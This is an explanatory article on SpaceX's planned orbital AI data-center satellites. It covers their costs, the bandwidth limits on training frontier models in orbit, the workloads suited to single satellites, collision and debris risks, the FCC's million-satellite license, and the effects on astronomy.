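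High prices may not last. In the summer of 2026, SpaceX signed $6.7 billion of cloud contracts that run for only six months, according to Dolphin Research. These customers are paying for computing they can use immediately. They have not agreed to pay the same prices in 2029, but a satellite's operator has to find customers for five years.

Urgency also justifies spending more on the ground. Musk told analysts that SpaceX wants far more power and cooling than its GPUs need, because the GPUs cost so much more than the equipment around them. By van Berkel's figures, a second set of electrical and cooling equipment for a 120 kW rack would cost $2.3 million to $3.4 million. That is more than the $1.5 million premium for the satellite, but the equipment lasts for several generations of chips, and a company needs only enough spare equipment to avoid delays. An owner who would pay a third more to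 get a rack running in orbit should also be willing to pay for gas engines, batteries and a remote site.

The argument from speed also holds only if chips would otherwise sit idle. On the same call, Musk said memory was a tighter bottleneck than processors, with memory output growing about 20 percent a year while demand for AI computing grew by 200 percent. If memory limits the industry, the time spent testing a rack, loading it on a rocket and starting it in orbit is lost revenue. A month's delay between the factory and the first customer would cost as much as orbit saves on electricity.

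For now, regulators also limit how fast SpaceX can add computing in orbit. Forethought notes that SpaceX's site approvals allow 145 Starship launches a year, and estimates that this is enough for about half a gigawatt of computing. At AI1's planned weight and with 79 tons of cargo per flight, those launches would carry 0.8 GW. SpaceX added 0.4 GW on the ground in the second quarter of 2026 alone.

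SpaceX may still choose to launch satellites that lose money at first. If Starship becomes fully reusable, the company could be the only supplier of cheap heavy launches for several years, and Forethought argues that it would have good reason to use that time to establish itself before a competitor catches up. SpaceX's customers don't have that reason and can wait for the price to fall. Google, which rents computing from SpaceX and plans its own satellites, expects that to take until the mid-2030s.

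## Whether frontier models could be trained in orbit

The cost comparison equates an AI1 satellite with a rack on the ground, which is fair only for work that fits on one rack. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, takes thousands of racks. With the lasers SpaceX plans for AI1, ordinary training methods could keep the chips busy on only about fifty satellites, or 6 MW. Flying satellites close together or exchanging results less often could raise that limit a great deal, but both are unproven at the scale a frontier model needs. Separate satellites would work well for serving users and for much of reinforcement learning.

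### How developers divide a training run

In each step of training, the chips run a large batch of text through the model and calculate a gradient, which consists of one number per parameter giving the direction and size of the adjustment needed. They then adjust all the parameters and start on the next batch.

No single chip can hold a large model during training. Wojdyla (2026), in *Expert parallelism at hero scale*, counts 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, the gradients and the optimizer's records. A model with 535 billion parameters therefore needs about 8.6 terabytes (TB) of memory, and an Nvidia B200 GPU has about 0.2 TB. So developers combine several ways of splitting the work across chips.

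| Method | How it splits the work | What the chips send |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Each group of chips has a full copy of the model and processes part of the batch | Gradients for every parameter, once per step |
| Tensor parallelism | Several chips share each matrix multiplication | Partial results, several times in every layer |
| Pipeline parallelism | Each group of chips holds some of the model's layers | The last layer's output for each token, and a gradient on the way back |
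| Expert parallelism | Each chip holds some of the "experts" | Each token's data, to its experts and back, in most layers |

A mixture-of-experts model has parallel blocks, called experts, within a layer. It sends each token through only a few of them, which saves computing but not memory.

Marin 535B-A23B, an open model from the research organization Open Athena, can be used to estimate this traffic. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that the model finished pretraining on November 5, 2026, after 18 trillion tokens at 46.1 million tokens per step, or about 390,000 steps. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026), dated September 3, says the run had begun a couple of weeks earlier, so it lasted about 77 days and each step took around 17 seconds. The model uses 23 billion of its parameters for each token. At the 21.5 percent of peak speed that Wojdyla reports,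 the run would have needed about ten racks of 72 GPUs, assuming 16-bit arithmetic.

If ten AI1s computed at the same speed, they could divide the model's layers among themselves in a chain (pipeline parallelism). Each satellite would send about half a terabit per second to its neighbors, which AI1's lasers could carry. Splitting matrix multiplications (tensor parallelism) or experts (expert parallelism) between two satellites would take roughly 3 to 10 terabits per second, depending on the method, which is too much for the lasers. Tensor and expert parallelism therefore have to stay inside a satellite, where the rack's own network can handle them. Pipeline and data parallelism can run between satellites, within limits.

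### What one terabit per second can carry

Musk expects the satellites to work together. In The Singju Post's transcript, he says the lasers can connect these "racks of compute" to each other or to Starlink. The table compares how fast one rack can send data in one direction over each kind of network. The figure for the GB300's internal network is Nvidia's rating of 0.9 TB per second for each GPU. For a rack in a ground data center, van Berkel gives 72 links of 100 GB per second.

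| Network | Capacity per rack | Time to send 2 TB |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a GB300 rack | 65 TB per second | 0.03 seconds |
| Between racks on the ground | 7.2 TB per second | 0.3 seconds |
| AI1's lasers | 0.125 TB per second | 16 seconds |

A full set of gradients for a trillion-parameter model takes up two terabytes, at 2 bytes per parameter. During training, every copy of the model needs the average of all the copies' gradients. In the usual method, each copy sends about twice the size of the gradients, or about four terabytes, which takes 32 seconds on AI1's lasers. A Marin training step took 17 seconds in total. If a trillion-parameter model had steps of the same length and each satellite held a full copy, exchanging gradients would take nearly twice as long as the computing.

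Adding satellites makes this worse because it shortens the computing time but not the time needed to exchange gradients. Marin's gradients total 1.07 TB, so ten satellites, each with a full copy of the model, would take 17 seconds to exchange them, the same time they would spend computing. Twenty satellites would compute for 8.5 seconds but still need 17 seconds for the exchange.

Arranging the satellites in chains reduces the data each one must exchange, because it shares gradients only for the layers it holds. The best arrangement for Marin is about five chains of nine satellites. Beyond that, the laser links limit the training speed, and each extra satellite adds less. A gigawatt of AI1s, about 8,300 satellites, could finish a step in 0.4 seconds at best, with one layer on each satellite. The chips would compute for only 0.02 seconds of that and be idle about 95 percent of the time. Racks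 on the ground, in the same arrangement, would exchange the data in 0.007 seconds.

Those figures depend on Marin's batch size. A bigger batch would help, but past a certain size the model learns less from each token. A bigger model wouldn't help much, because the gradients and the computing grow together. Faster chips would reach the limit with fewer satellites.

Fifty AI1s could still do about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, slightly less than the 2 × 10²⁵ that Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) compares to the generation of GPT-4 and Llama 3. Based on the article's figures, a gigawatt site on the ground could do about 3 × 10²⁷, nearly two hundred times as much.

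#### Latency

Musk's point that the satellites are only about 3 milliseconds away doesn't address this problem. The figure is right for a satellite overhead, but satellites in a dawn-dusk orbit never pass over the equator at noon. A user at the equator at that time would need a relay of roughly 11,000 km, which adds about 37 milliseconds each way, still a short delay compared with the time a model takes to write an answer.

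Latency is the delay before the first bit arrives, and bandwidth is the number of bits that arrive each second after that. At 1 terabit per second, sending 2 TB takes 16 seconds over any distance, and a latency of 3 milliseconds adds 0.02 percent to that time. Van Berkel cites a performance model from the Belgian research center IMEC in which latency is negligible for training but matters for inference. In the same model, communication takes 20 to 50 percent of the time needed to train the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on the ground, where developers already buy the fastest networks they can get.

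### Van Berkel's hundredfold penalty

Van Berkel's July 2026 paper compares 8,000 racks on the ground with 8,000 satellites, each carrying one rack. The satellites fly either in a flat grid with four laser links each or in a cube with six, and each link carries 100 gigabits per second, like Starlink's current lasers. He measures each network by its bisection bandwidth, the amount of data it can carry per second between one half of the machines and the other. He estimates that training a trillion-parameter model takes about 500,000 operations for every byte that has to cross between the halves. The last column of the table follows from that estimate and a ground speed of 2 × 10²¹ operations per second. The rows for AI1 and for faster links apply his method to other lasers.

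| Network | Bisection bandwidth | Training time compared with the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Racks on the ground | 28,800 TB per second | 1 |
| Flat grid, 100 gigabits per second per link | 2.25 TB per second | 1,800 times |
| Cube, 100 gigabits per second per link | 10 TB per second | 400 times |
| Cube, AI1's terabit shared among six links | 17 TB per second | 240 times |
| Flat grid, 10 terabits per second per link | 225 TB per second | 18 times |
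| Cube, 10 terabits per second per link | 1,000 TB per second | 4 times |

He estimates that training costs would rise more than a hundredfold, but calls this a rough indication from a crude model. AI1's terabit of capacity hardly changes this estimate, because the satellite would have to divide it among several neighbors.

Two of his assumptions are far from current practice. He assumes a million tokens per step, while Marin used 46 times as many, which would reduce the penalty. He also assumes that every parameter is used to process every token. In Marin only one in 23 is, so the chips do much less computing for each gradient they send, which would increase the penalty. Correcting both assumptions only halves the penalty.

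More importantly, he gives each rack a full copy of the model and leaves out the option of dividing the layers among satellites, which lowers the penalty to about twenty in the Marin example. But chips make up about two-thirds of the cost of AI computing, so a penalty of twenty rules out frontier training on AI1 as firmly as a penalty of several hundred.

Van Berkel concludes that affordable frontier training in orbit is not credible within two to three years, and that even ten years looks optimistic. The shorter forecast seems right, since SpaceX has not shown a satellite with links close to what training would need. The ten-year forecast is much weaker because it relies on his view that there are "no obvious alternatives" to constantly averaging gradients. Developers have been testing ways to average them far less often.

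### Satellites a few hundred meters apart

Google's Suncatcher project tries to give satellites the kind of network that training needs. Distance is the main limit on today's space lasers. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculate that a beam from a 10 cm telescope spreads to a radius of at least 95 m after 5,000 km, so a similar telescope at the other end catches only 1.6 microwatts of a 5-watt beam. The fast fiber-optic transceivers in data centers need about 240 microwatts in total to run 24 channels, each a different color of light.

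Received power falls with the square of the distance, so halving the distance quadruples the power. Within about 300 km, two satellites could use all 24 channels at 400 gigabits per second each, for a total of 9.6 terabits per second.

At even shorter range, a beam needs less width, so several small telescopes can replace one large one. Four beams fit into the same opening at 1.25 km and sixteen at 320 m. Sixteen full beams would carry about 154 terabits per second, more than twice what a rack on the ground can send. So far, the Google team has sent 800 gigabits per second each way across a short gap on a laboratory bench, a twelfth of what it wants from a single beam.

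The satellites would have to fly in formation to stay that close. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues simulated 81 satellites within a radius of 1 km, at an average altitude of 650 km. Each follows a slightly different ellipse around Earth, but all the orbits take the same time, so the group stays together without constant thrust. The formation changes shape twice per orbit, and the distance between neighbors varies between about 100 and 200 m. Earth's equatorial bulge slowly pulls the formation apart. To correct for that, a satellite would have to change its velocity by less than 3 meters per second a year for each kilometer it is from the center.

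If each satellite carried as much computing as an AI1, 81 of them would make a 10 MW cluster. The number of satellites grows with the square of the cluster's radius, so a gigawatt would fit within about 10 km. The outermost satellites would need to change velocity by up to 30 meters per second a year to hold formation, about half of what an AI1 might need to offset drag at 600 km. With four 10-terabit links per satellite, the Marin exchange that takes 0.4 seconds on AI1's lasers would take about 0.01 seconds. By this estimate, the exchange would take less time than the computing, so the network would no longer be the bottleneck.

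However, SpaceX couldn't fly AI1s 100 m apart without risking a collision, because their 70 m wingspan could leave as little as 30 m between panels. The satellites would need wider spacing, which would mean fewer beams per telescope. Van Berkel points out that 8,000 satellites would have to steer 32,000 to 48,000 beams at once, and reroute traffic and rebalance the work whenever a satellite failed.

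Google and Planet plan to launch two prototype satellites by early 2027. These could show whether a fast link works between moving satellites, but not whether 81 satellites, let alone thousands, would hold formation.

### One large structure instead of many satellites

Another way to avoid slow lasers is to put many racks on one spacecraft and connect them with cables. The 150-ton satellite that Gaalema and colleagues propose would have 16 MW of computing, as much as 130 AI1s. Bargatin and colleagues propose hanging thousands of small computing nodes along a tether that contains optical fibers and is several to a few tens of kilometers long. A chain of 10,000 nodes would supply 20 MW. Tethers up to 31.7 km long have flown in low orbit, though without computers along them.

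Both teams nevertheless designed their structures for inference, and Bargatin and colleagues call the links needed for training "currently impractical in orbit". The limit comes partly from the designs, which spread the chips thinly, with 1 or 2 kW at each point, to make cooling easier, and so give up the fast network that joins 72 GPUs inside a rack. A satellite with 130 complete racks and ground-style fiber between them could train a model as well as a small data center can, but its builders would have to move the heat from all those racks to very large radiators.

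Larger satellites would also need fast lasers once a training run outgrew one spacecraft. Van Berkel finds that putting eight times as much computing in each satellite, while keeping the total the same, cuts the number of links across the middle of his cube from 400 to 100 on each side. Each laser would then have to be four times faster to maintain the same total capacity.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues considered single structures too big for any rocket to launch whole, but preferred separate satellites. People or robots would have to assemble the large structures in space, the frames would add weight, and the craft would be less able to maneuver around debris.

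### Training methods that communicate rarely

The other approach is to send less data over the same lasers. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others, then sends the total change in its parameters since the last exchange. A second optimizer averages these changes and applies them to a shared model, and every site continues from there. Epoch AI reports that sites could train for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in performance.

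A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the model in pieces while training continues and shortens each number to 4 bits. It needs about a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary data parallelism.

AI1's terabit-per-second link is more than fast enough to exchange model updates. At 4 bits per parameter, an update for a trillion-parameter model is 0.5 TB, which a satellite could send in 4 seconds. If each training step took 17 seconds and the satellites exchanged updates every 100 steps, they would do so about every half hour. Google DeepMind (2026) says it trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, at least 200 times slower than AI1's.

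The number of bits an update needs is still uncertain. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated training over long fiber links and found that a small network trained to completion needed about 5 bits per value. For a 70-million-parameter language model, 1 bit was enough early in training. A few of the bits are much more sensitive to errors than the rest. Each block of 32 values shares a scale factor, and the language model's training collapsed when one in a million of the bits in those factors was wrong. An optical link in orbit would therefore need to check the scale factors in every update for errors.

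#### What it costs in quality

The copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, and averaging them loses some of what each has learned. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) describes this loss as a trade-off for reducing communication. Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If each further eightfold increase in sites had the same effect, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a single data center to produce an equally good model.

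The penalty for a gigawatt of AI1s depends on how the operator groups the satellites. If each of the 8,300 satellites were a separate site, the extrapolation would give a penalty of 5.8. If groups of 45 trained together by ordinary methods, the number of sites would fall to about 184 and the penalty to 2.8. That is far better than twenty, but it would still nearly triple the cost of a training run.

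More recent results suggest the loss could be smaller. Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens with eight separate groups of chips. The model averaged 69.8 percent on text tests, compared with 70.1 for ordinary training, and did slightly better on images. Models of up to 9 billion parameters also matched ordinary training, and the researchers say the method compares better at larger scale. But nobody has published a comparable test with a hundred or more groups and a frontier-sized model.

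#### Failures and eclipses

Their method also suits orbit because the groups don't wait for one another. A central program combines whatever updates have arrived, and a group that has stopped catches up later. The team simulated 2.4 million chips, each failing once a year, so that one failed about every 13 seconds. Ordinary training spent 40 percent of its time on useful work, even when it could continue with fewer chips. Training with sixteen independent groups spent 86 percent.

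That is close to what a gigawatt of computing in orbit could face. At the error rates in Google's radiation test, 600,000 GPUs would have an uncorrectable memory error about every 15 seconds. A single synchronized run would make hardly any progress between interruptions. Silent errors, whose effect on training is still uncertain, would be even more frequent.

Eclipses would interrupt training too. At the height of the eclipse season, a satellite at 600 km is in shadow for about a fifth of each orbit. In one of Reddy's simulations, a small language model's final loss (its prediction error) was about 2 percent higher when each site missed a fifth of the exchanges. Satellites flying close together would enter the shadow at almost the same time, so an operator could pause the whole group at once. Larger batteries would avoid the problem.

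#### The largest runs so far

Public runs using these methods are much smaller than frontier runs. The largest finished one appears to be Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model that contributors trained over the internet and released in March 2026. Two larger figures come from demonstrations. 0G, a company that sells decentralized computing, cites 107 billion parameters for its DiLoCoX framework. Cruz reports in *Orion-100B* a 100-billion-parameter run on 48 GPUs in five American data centers. It ended after two days and 1.1 billion tokens, about 1/16,000 of the number Marin used.

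Orion-100B sent pipeline traffic over ordinary internet connections. Each GPU held a few layers, and the developers compressed the data passing between GPUs 64-fold. According to Cruz, the system ran about 65 percent as fast during training as GPUs in one building would have. If that compression also works in a complete training run, satellites could form much longer chains than AI1's terabit bandwidth would otherwise allow.

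Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth as much computing as frontier models such as Grok 4. The computing used in these runs was growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier models. Epoch AI expects bandwidth to be a smaller obstacle than getting enough chips, and SpaceX would already have the chips if it launched a gigawatt of them.

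Low-communication training also weakens the case for going to orbit. If a developer can train one model across many distant sites, those sites can be on the ground, wherever the grid has spare power. Epoch AI describes large technology companies linking gigawatt sites this way, so that none of them has to find 10 GW in one place. A method that could link a hundred groups of satellites would also link a hundred 10 MW sites in Texas, where technicians could still replace the chips.

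### Which work suits a single satellite

Pretraining on huge amounts of text is only one part of developing and running a frontier model. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and the developers adjust the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. After that, they run the model to respond to users.

| Work | What has to travel | Fit for separate AI1s |
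|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Gradients for the whole model, every step | Poor at frontier scale |
| Reinforcement learning: generating attempts | New parameters now and then, and text back | Good |
| Reinforcement learning: updating the model | Gradients for the whole model, every update | Poor at frontier scale |
| Serving users | Questions and answers | Good |

Serving a trained model is the simplest case. A rack of 72 Rubin GPUs has 20.7 TB of fast memory, and a trillion-parameter model takes 1 TB at one byte per parameter. Van Berkel expects a single satellite to be able to run such a model soon, and he finds that memory speed limits serving more than the network does. Bargatin and colleagues estimate that typical inference needs about 10 gigabits per second of communication per megawatt, or 1.2 gigabits per second for an AI1 at its average load.

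Bandwidth to the ground would become a constraint only for a very large fleet. A gigawatt of satellites would need about 10 terabits per second, and Bargatin and colleagues estimate that the Starlink network could carry ten times that with 5,000 satellites. A 100 GW fleet would need ten times the capacity of that network.

Some people have argued instead that space suits training and that inference should stay near its users. Gaalema and colleagues describe an industry survey that took this view, partly because it put the delay to the ground at over 100 milliseconds. That delay matters little for an answer that takes several seconds to write, though it would be annoying in a phone call. Nvidia is also aiming at inference, and describes Kyber Galaxy, the computer SpaceX plans to fly, as providing "data center-class inference in space".

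Generating attempts for reinforcement learning is the same kind of work as serving users. Each satellite would need a fresh copy of the model from time to time, and a neighboring satellite could send it 1 TB of parameters in 8 seconds at 1 terabit per second. The text sent back would be tiny by comparison. The copy can be somewhat out of date, since Epoch AI says developers often let the generating chips run two to five updates behind so the chips don't have to stop while new parameters arrive.

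The satellites are less suitable when attempts at a task involve running software or browsing websites, as many AI agent tasks do. An AI1 satellite has only 36 ordinary processors, so computers on the ground would have to do much of that work.

#### How much computing each kind of work takes

Frontier developers don't publish a full breakdown of how they use their computing. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, roughly $2 billion of it on inference (serving users) and $5 billion on research and development. Most of the $5 billion went to experiments rather than to the final training runs of released models. Many experiments are small enough to run on one rack or a few. These figures are two years old, and the balance has probably moved toward inference, which Bargatin and colleagues see as the source of most growth in demand.

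Reinforcement learning has grown as well. When xAI introduced Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart with about as much computing for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Most of the computing for reinforcement learning goes to generating attempts at problems, because chips produce text one token at a time and spend much of the time waiting for memory. In INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model that the startup Prime Intellect trained with volunteers' machines, generating attempts took four times as much computing as updating the model, according to Epoch AI. If both ratios held for a frontier model, about 40 percent of its training computation could run on satellites that don't exchange gradients.

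## Whether there is room in orbit

Satellites that work alone do not need to fly in tight formation, so SpaceX could in principle spread them widely. Musk said in June that space would not get crowded, which is true of the total volume. But SpaceX plans to put its satellites in a few narrow bands, where a million could probably coexist only if very few lost control. Serious harm to astronomy would begin at around 100,000 satellites. Musk's terawatt a year would eventually require tens of millions of satellites the size of AI1.

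### Why volume is the wrong measure

Amazon, which is building a rival to Starlink, told regulators that SpaceX's plan would put a "wall of satellites" in the way of other companies' rockets. SpaceX answers in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) that the constellation would occupy 0.005 percent of the 1.1 trillion cubic kilometers between 500 and 2,000 km in altitude. It gets this figure by drawing a tube 1 km wide around each of its 1,544 orbital paths, for a total of about 55 million cubic kilometers.

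Satellites can collide even if they take up a small share of the space in orbit, just as cars collide on roads that cover a small share of a country. The risk depends on how many satellites use the same paths and where those paths cross. The table shows the layout given in the same document. The gaps in the last column follow from the number of satellites on each path.

| Group | Altitude | Tilt to the equator | Satellites | Gap between neighbors on a path |
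|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower tilted orbits | 686 to 718 km | about 30 degrees | 249,750 | 133 km |
| Lower dawn-dusk rings | 707 to 744 km | 97 to 98 degrees | 244,882 | 4 km |
| Upper tilted orbits | 946 to 978 km | about 30 degrees | 249,750 | 138 km |
| Upper dawn-dusk rings | 967 to 1,002 km | 99 degrees | 253,858 | 4 km |

Half the constellation would fly in 44 dawn-dusk rings, each with more than 11,000 satellites in single file. About two satellites would pass any point on a ring each second. Neighboring rings would be less than 2 km apart in altitude.

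Satellites in the same ring travel in the same direction at the same speed, so a gap of 4 km is safe as long as each one holds its place. The danger comes from satellites on other paths. *Rings in the Sky* (Boley, Lawler and Rein, 2026) models SpaceX's rings as an X, with some satellites crossing the equator northbound at dawn and others at dusk. The two streams would meet over the equator almost head-on, at nearly 15 km per second, and only the difference in altitude would keep them apart. Earth-observation satellites in other sun-synchronous orbits would cross the rings near the poles at around 8 km per second. The tilted orbits overlap the dawn-dusk rings by 11 km in altitude, and satellites in the two groups would cross at about 10 km per second.

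### What a dead satellite would do

A working satellite can avoid a collision with very little thrust. If it changes its speed by 1 cm per second half a day before the predicted collision, it will be about 1.3 km from where it would otherwise have been at that time. A dead satellite cannot maneuver, so every working one has to avoid it.

A simple estimate treats the satellites like molecules in a gas:

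collisions per second = n × A × v

Here n is the number of satellites per cubic kilometer, A is the combined target area of the two satellites in square kilometers, and v is their crossing speed in kilometers per second. Suppose a satellite in the lower dawn-dusk rings fails and sinks into the tilted orbits just below. That group has one satellite for every 40,000 cubic kilometers, and the failed satellite spends a third of its time at the latitudes the group covers. SpaceX has told the FCC that each satellite will have an area of about 800 square meters, including panels and radiators, so a combined target of 1,000 square meters is a low assumption. The failed satellite would have 2.6 collisions a year if nothing moved out of its way, and it would take one to two years to sink through the group.

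A dead satellite would come within 1 km of a working one about 22 times a day, so the risk depends heavily on how many satellites are dead at any time. The next table is based on an assumed one-in-ten-million chance of collision per close pass, even after the working satellite has moved.

| Share of a million satellites that are dead | Close passes a day | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2,200 | one every 12 years |
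| 1 in 1,000 | 22,000 | about one a year |
| 1 in 100 | 220,000 | about eight a year |

The first row matches SpaceX's record. In March 2026 the company said it was operating more than 10,000 satellites, had over 20,000 satellite-years of experience, and had only one inactive satellite in orbit. It reported to the FCC about 144,000 avoidance maneuvers in the six months ending in May 2025, or around 40 a year per satellite. SpaceX says it maneuvers at a much lower level of risk than other operators do, so the high count partly reflects caution. No other company has comparable experience, and SpaceX's record is good evidence that software can manage traffic on this scale.

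Starlink's record is weaker evidence about dead satellites. Starlinks fly mostly below 600 km, where drag removes a dead one within a few years, so a count of those still in orbit leaves out failed satellites that have already burned up. A dead AI1 at 985 km would probably stay up for decades. If the upper half of the constellation lost 50 satellites a year and each took 50 years to fall, 2,500 would accumulate there. An AI1 with failed chips or a leaking radiator can still steer if its power, thrusters and controls work, so it would not necessarily count as dead here.

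SpaceX plans to release new satellites at low altitude, so that those with early faults fall quickly, and to carry enough propellant to bring old ones down. This adds traffic lower down, because each year 200,000 replacements would go up and as many old satellites would come down. SpaceX says Starlinks take 15 to 17 days to climb to their working altitude. If AI1s took 16 days each way, about 17,500 would be in transit at any time, roughly as many as all the active satellites in orbit today. (There are more than 16,000, according to AIP, the American Institute of Physics.)

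#### Losing control of the whole fleet

Avoiding collisions also depends on operators knowing where everything is. *An Orbital House of Cards* (Thiele, Heiland and colleagues, 2025) measures this dependence with the CRASH Clock, which estimates how soon a catastrophic collision could happen if satellites stopped maneuvering or operators lost track of them. A severe solar storm could cause both by damaging electronics and swelling the upper atmosphere.

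The orbits of SpaceX's satellites would keep them apart at first. But if the 250,000 in the lower tilted orbits drifted out of their pattern, two would collide every two or three minutes, according to the gas estimate.

One collision can do lasting damage. In 2009 a working Iridium communications satellite and a dead Russian satellite collided at 11.7 km per second. According to *Chain Reactions in Space* (2025), they weighed 560 and 950 kg, and the collision produced more than 2,300 pieces of debris. Two AI1s would have nearly three times their combined mass. But most of an AI1's area is thin panel, so many collisions would tear off part of an array without shattering both satellites.

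Operators can't steer around most small debris, because they can't track it. *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth*, a March 2026 paper by the astronomer Geoffrey Marcy, cites more than a million objects between 1 and 10 cm across in low orbit. If they were spread evenly up to an altitude of 2,000 km, one would hit each AI1 about once a decade, usually in the solar array. A million AI1s would take around 100,000 hits a year, and each hit would release more fragments. Marcy warns of a Kessler syndrome, a chain reaction in which debris from collisions causes further collisions. Using fewer, larger satellites wouldn't reduce the number of hits, because the same power would require the same total panel area.

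### What the FCC licensed

The FCC's Space Bureau granted SpaceX's application on November 25, 2026, in order DA 26-1273, and rejected petitions against it from Amazon, Viasat and the American Astronomical Society. The license covers up to a million satellites in six altitude bands between 500 and 1,002 km. Marcia Smith lists the license's deadlines in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026). The last column assumes that every satellite is an AI1.

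| Deadline | Satellites | Computing power |
|---|---|---|
| November 25, 2033 | 1 | 120 to 150 kW |
| November 25, 2035 | 100,000 | 12 to 15 GW |
| November 25, 2038 | 500,000 | 60 to 75 GW |
| November 25, 2040 | 1,000,000 | 120 to 150 GW |

The full license would therefore provide about an eighth of the capacity Musk eventually wants to add every year. At the rate he hopes to reach at the end of 2029, SpaceX would use up the license in 18 months. His fleet would level off at five terawatts, which a million satellites could supply only if each produced 5 megawatts. Each would need 20,000 square meters of solar array, eight times as much as the International Space Station has carried.

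The deadlines give little indication of whether SpaceX will build the constellation. Canales notes that the company did not have to post a bond, a deposit that an operator can lose if it misses a deadline. Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026) reports that SpaceX must tell the FCC twice a year how many satellites it has deployed and how many it has removed from operation.

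Radio spectrum is a minor issue because the satellites will communicate mostly by laser. According to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*, they are allowed to use 18.8 to 19.3 GHz to transmit to the ground and 28.6 to 29.1 GHz to receive, but only for backup and emergency control. SpaceX has to accept interference from other operators and stop any transmission that causes harmful interference to them.

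The debris conditions matter more. The FCC accepted SpaceX's debris plan only below 600 km, and GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026) reports that four of the six bands still need an approved plan. All four groups in the March layout are above 600 km, as is the 600 to 800 km range that Musk gave for AI1 in June. A later SpaceX filing adds lower orbits. The filing gives the total as a million satellites, but Boley and colleagues found that its groups add up to 1,198,120. If the four higher groups have not changed, the new lower groups hold about 200,000 satellites, enough for 24 to 30 GW of AI1s. SpaceX could therefore launch a large first fleet under the present approval, but not most of the constellation.

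#### What the FCC left to others

The FCC held that effects on the environment and astronomy were outside its jurisdiction, according to Smith. SpaceX had argued for this result, saying that the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the effects of major decisions, excludes activities whose effects fall entirely outside the United States. SpaceX added that the Federal Aviation Administration already reviews launches.

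The argument is reasonable for launches but less convincing for satellites that burn up over the whole planet, including the United States. It also leaves no one regulating satellite brightness. The American Astronomical Society said the FCC needed to consider astronomy because no other licensing agency could. The Secure World Foundation, which works on the sustainable use of space, had asked for a technical review covering launches, reentries and the cumulative effect on the night sky. It called the applications for orbital data centers "a qualitative shift" in scale.

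The FCC's authority over traffic in orbit is also in dispute. AIP reports that House Science Committee leaders oppose the space operations requirements in the licensing rules the FCC adopted in July, saying the requirements exceed the agency's powers. Congress could give that authority to another agency, but until it does, regulation will depend heavily on SpaceX keeping its promises.

### The night sky

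Astronomers measure brightness in magnitudes. Lower numbers mean brighter objects, and a difference of five magnitudes is a factor of 100 in brightness. People with good eyesight can see stars down to about magnitude 6 or 7 under a dark sky. SpaceX aims to keep its satellites fainter than magnitude 7, the limit that the International Astronomical Union (IAU) recommends at altitudes up to 550 km. The limit is stricter for higher satellites, about magnitude 7.7 at 1,000 km, because they move more slowly across a telescope's detector.

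Marcy's paper gives the highest brightness estimates, but for satellites much larger than AI1. Its 5 GW structures, 4 km across, would look almost as wide as the Moon and reach magnitude −5 to −7, brighter than Venus. Marcy scales up from a Starlink V2 Mini, which has 105 square meters of panels and a magnitude of 6 to 7.5. By the same method, an AI1 of 800 square meters would have a magnitude of about 4 to 5, visible to the naked eye outside cities.

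Boley and colleagues instead treat each satellite as a matte sphere that reflects 20 percent of the light falling on its 800 square meters. By their formula, an AI1 overhead at dusk would be around magnitude 0 to 1, as bright as the brightest stars. They expect real satellites to be much dimmer because of measures that reduce reflection. SpaceX would have to make AI1 several hundred times fainter than this model predicts to meet its target.

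SpaceX says it is testing ways to shade the satellite's body, radiators and arrays or point them away from observers. The dawn-dusk orbit helps because an array that faces the Sun is nearly edge-on to people directly below. Turning the array another 20 degrees would cut its power by about 6 percent, and AI1 has little power to spare.

At nightfall, a person under the dawn-dusk rings would have roughly 78,000 satellites above the horizon, compared with about 4,500 stars visible to the naked eye. Nearly all the satellites will be too faint to notice if SpaceX meets its brightness target. Boley and colleagues warn that they could easily outnumber the visible stars if SpaceX misses it by two or three magnitudes. The rings would remain in view for around two hours after sunset and before sunrise at many latitudes, and all day near the poles. The effect would be worst in winter, when the rings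 would cross otherwise dark skies.

#### What telescopes would lose

Large telescopes can detect satellites far too faint for people to see. Hainaut (2026), in *Large or bright satellite constellations*, simulated SpaceX's million satellites above the Very Large Telescope in Chile. More than an hour after full darkness, an average of over eight satellites would cross a five-minute exposure pointed straight up, and more than 20 would cross one pointed at the worst parts of the sky. He counts a strip 5 arcseconds wide as lost for each trail. The camera's field is 360 arcseconds across, so eight trails would spoil about 11 percent of the image, and 20 would spoil about 28 percent.

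Making the satellites fainter does not solve this, because the camera can detect objects hundreds of thousands of times fainter than the faintest satellite in the simulation, so every satellite leaves a trail. Keeping satellites fainter than magnitude 7 still helps the Vera C. Rubin Observatory, also in Chile, because brighter ones saturate its camera and create extra ghost trails. Hainaut recommends keeping the total number of satellites from all operators below about 100,000, even if they are all faint enough, so that observatories lose no more to trails than to ordinary technical downtime. SpaceX's license requires it to reach that number on its own by 2035.

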